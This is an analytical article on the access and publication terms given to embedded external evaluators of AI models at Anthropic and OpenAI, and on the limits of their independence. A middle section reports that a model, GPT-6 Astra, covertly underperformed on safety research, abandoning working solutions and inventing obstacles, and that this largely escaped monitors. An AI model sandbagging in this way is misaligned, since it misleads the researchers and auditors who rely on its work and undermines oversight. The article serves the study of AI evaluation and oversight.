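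Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic has no veto, an improvement on the terms of METR's October review, though redacting evidence can sometimes have the same effect as a veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the redactions as limited to certain sensitive findings. In the November assessment, which began two months before the announcement, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR's next report should show whether Anthropic now redacts less. Anthropic also works with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

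Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms of access at OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Neither Transluce nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

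The most important restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, so this restriction could keep the findings that matter most from the public. Transluce will send its complete report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which provides some protection if the committee acts on it.

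Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits as an essential part of the agreement.

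OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and with Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each agreement. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can choose what to investigate within that run. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. That seems fair, though such work can still make models safer.

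OpenAI can ask all four to delay publication. Both companies also chose their evaluators, and each member of Transluce's on-site team needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can reasonably screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but this means the company being evaluated decides who joins the team.

### Who could have found the covert underperformance?

OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (4 November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful).

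OpenAI voluntarily published this finding about its own model. Outsiders could have found some of it themselves, but other parts would have required access that only a few evaluators are now getting.

| Part of the finding | Access an outsider would probably have needed |
|---|---|
| Astra does worse on safety research | Black-box access and matched tasks |
| The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap | Black-box access to both models |
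| The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts | Its raw reasoning |
| OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour | The monitors or their records |
| The gap grew during reinforcement learning | Copies of the model saved at several stages of training |
| The exact cause | Unknown, since OpenAI did not find it either |

Anyone who could use Astra through OpenAI's API could have run the main comparison. An outsider would have needed roughly 500 graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10%, assuming the items were independent. Real tasks contain related items, so the test would have required more, but a university team could have run it.

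An outsider would also have needed a reason to run the test. OpenAI's staff had a reason because they used Astra for safety research and saw the work go wrong. An embedded evaluator who talked to those researchers might have heard about the problem. Someone with access only to the finished model would have had to suspect that its behavior depended on the purpose of a coding task.

Raw reasoning may be less informative for Astra than for earlier models. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged when it released the model that its reasoning was harder to monitor. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

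The underperformance is not always a sign of bad values. OpenAI said that for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, openly refusing would arguably have been right. But doing the work badly without saying so misleads the researchers who rely on it. It could also mislead auditors who used the same model in an audit.

The new agreements cover much of the access in the table. Transluce and Apollo can study models' reasoning, while METR can examine saved copies of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Together, they might find a problem like this in another model, but Transluce could not tell the public if they found it only in a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

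### The White House deadlines

On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntarily committing, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of keeping that commitment. Mowshowitz considers this plausible, though the agreements fall short of Altman's separate pledge.

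Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before the standards are set.

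The companies will hire these auditors themselves. EU law requires OpenAI to do the same for ChatGPT, but the accord is voluntary. Its value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

### Oversight or permission?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor's authority comes from the law, whereas METR has only the authority that Anthropic gives it and can take back. Michael Wagner observed the same "independence by permission" in Meta's election study.

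Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the standards for financial auditors would require METR's staff to withdraw from work on Anthropic. During the November assessment, one team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work.

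METR's record is the strongest evidence against the claim that it is too close to Anthropic, because an evaluator anxious to please the company would probably have said less. In 2026, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, reported that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked, and criticised how the company had described its speed-up. METR also told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence.

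METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A company that wanted a more lenient evaluator could choose not to renew the arrangement, and might not have to explain why. The public would not see any criticism that METR had decided against making.

Gyges's complaint about staffing is easier to fix. Six people cannot watch everything a frontier company does, but METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, which should let it hire more people. Expertise may be harder to acquire. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Outsiders cannot repeat most of the work in METR's November assessment without the same access.

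Even without a law, companies could make it harder to withdraw evaluators' access by publicly committing to regular assessments, because outsiders would notice when a company dropped out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which several companies shared their most capable internal models and METR assessed each company as a whole. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company was releasing a new model. The companies in the pilot still decided which non-public information METR could disclose.
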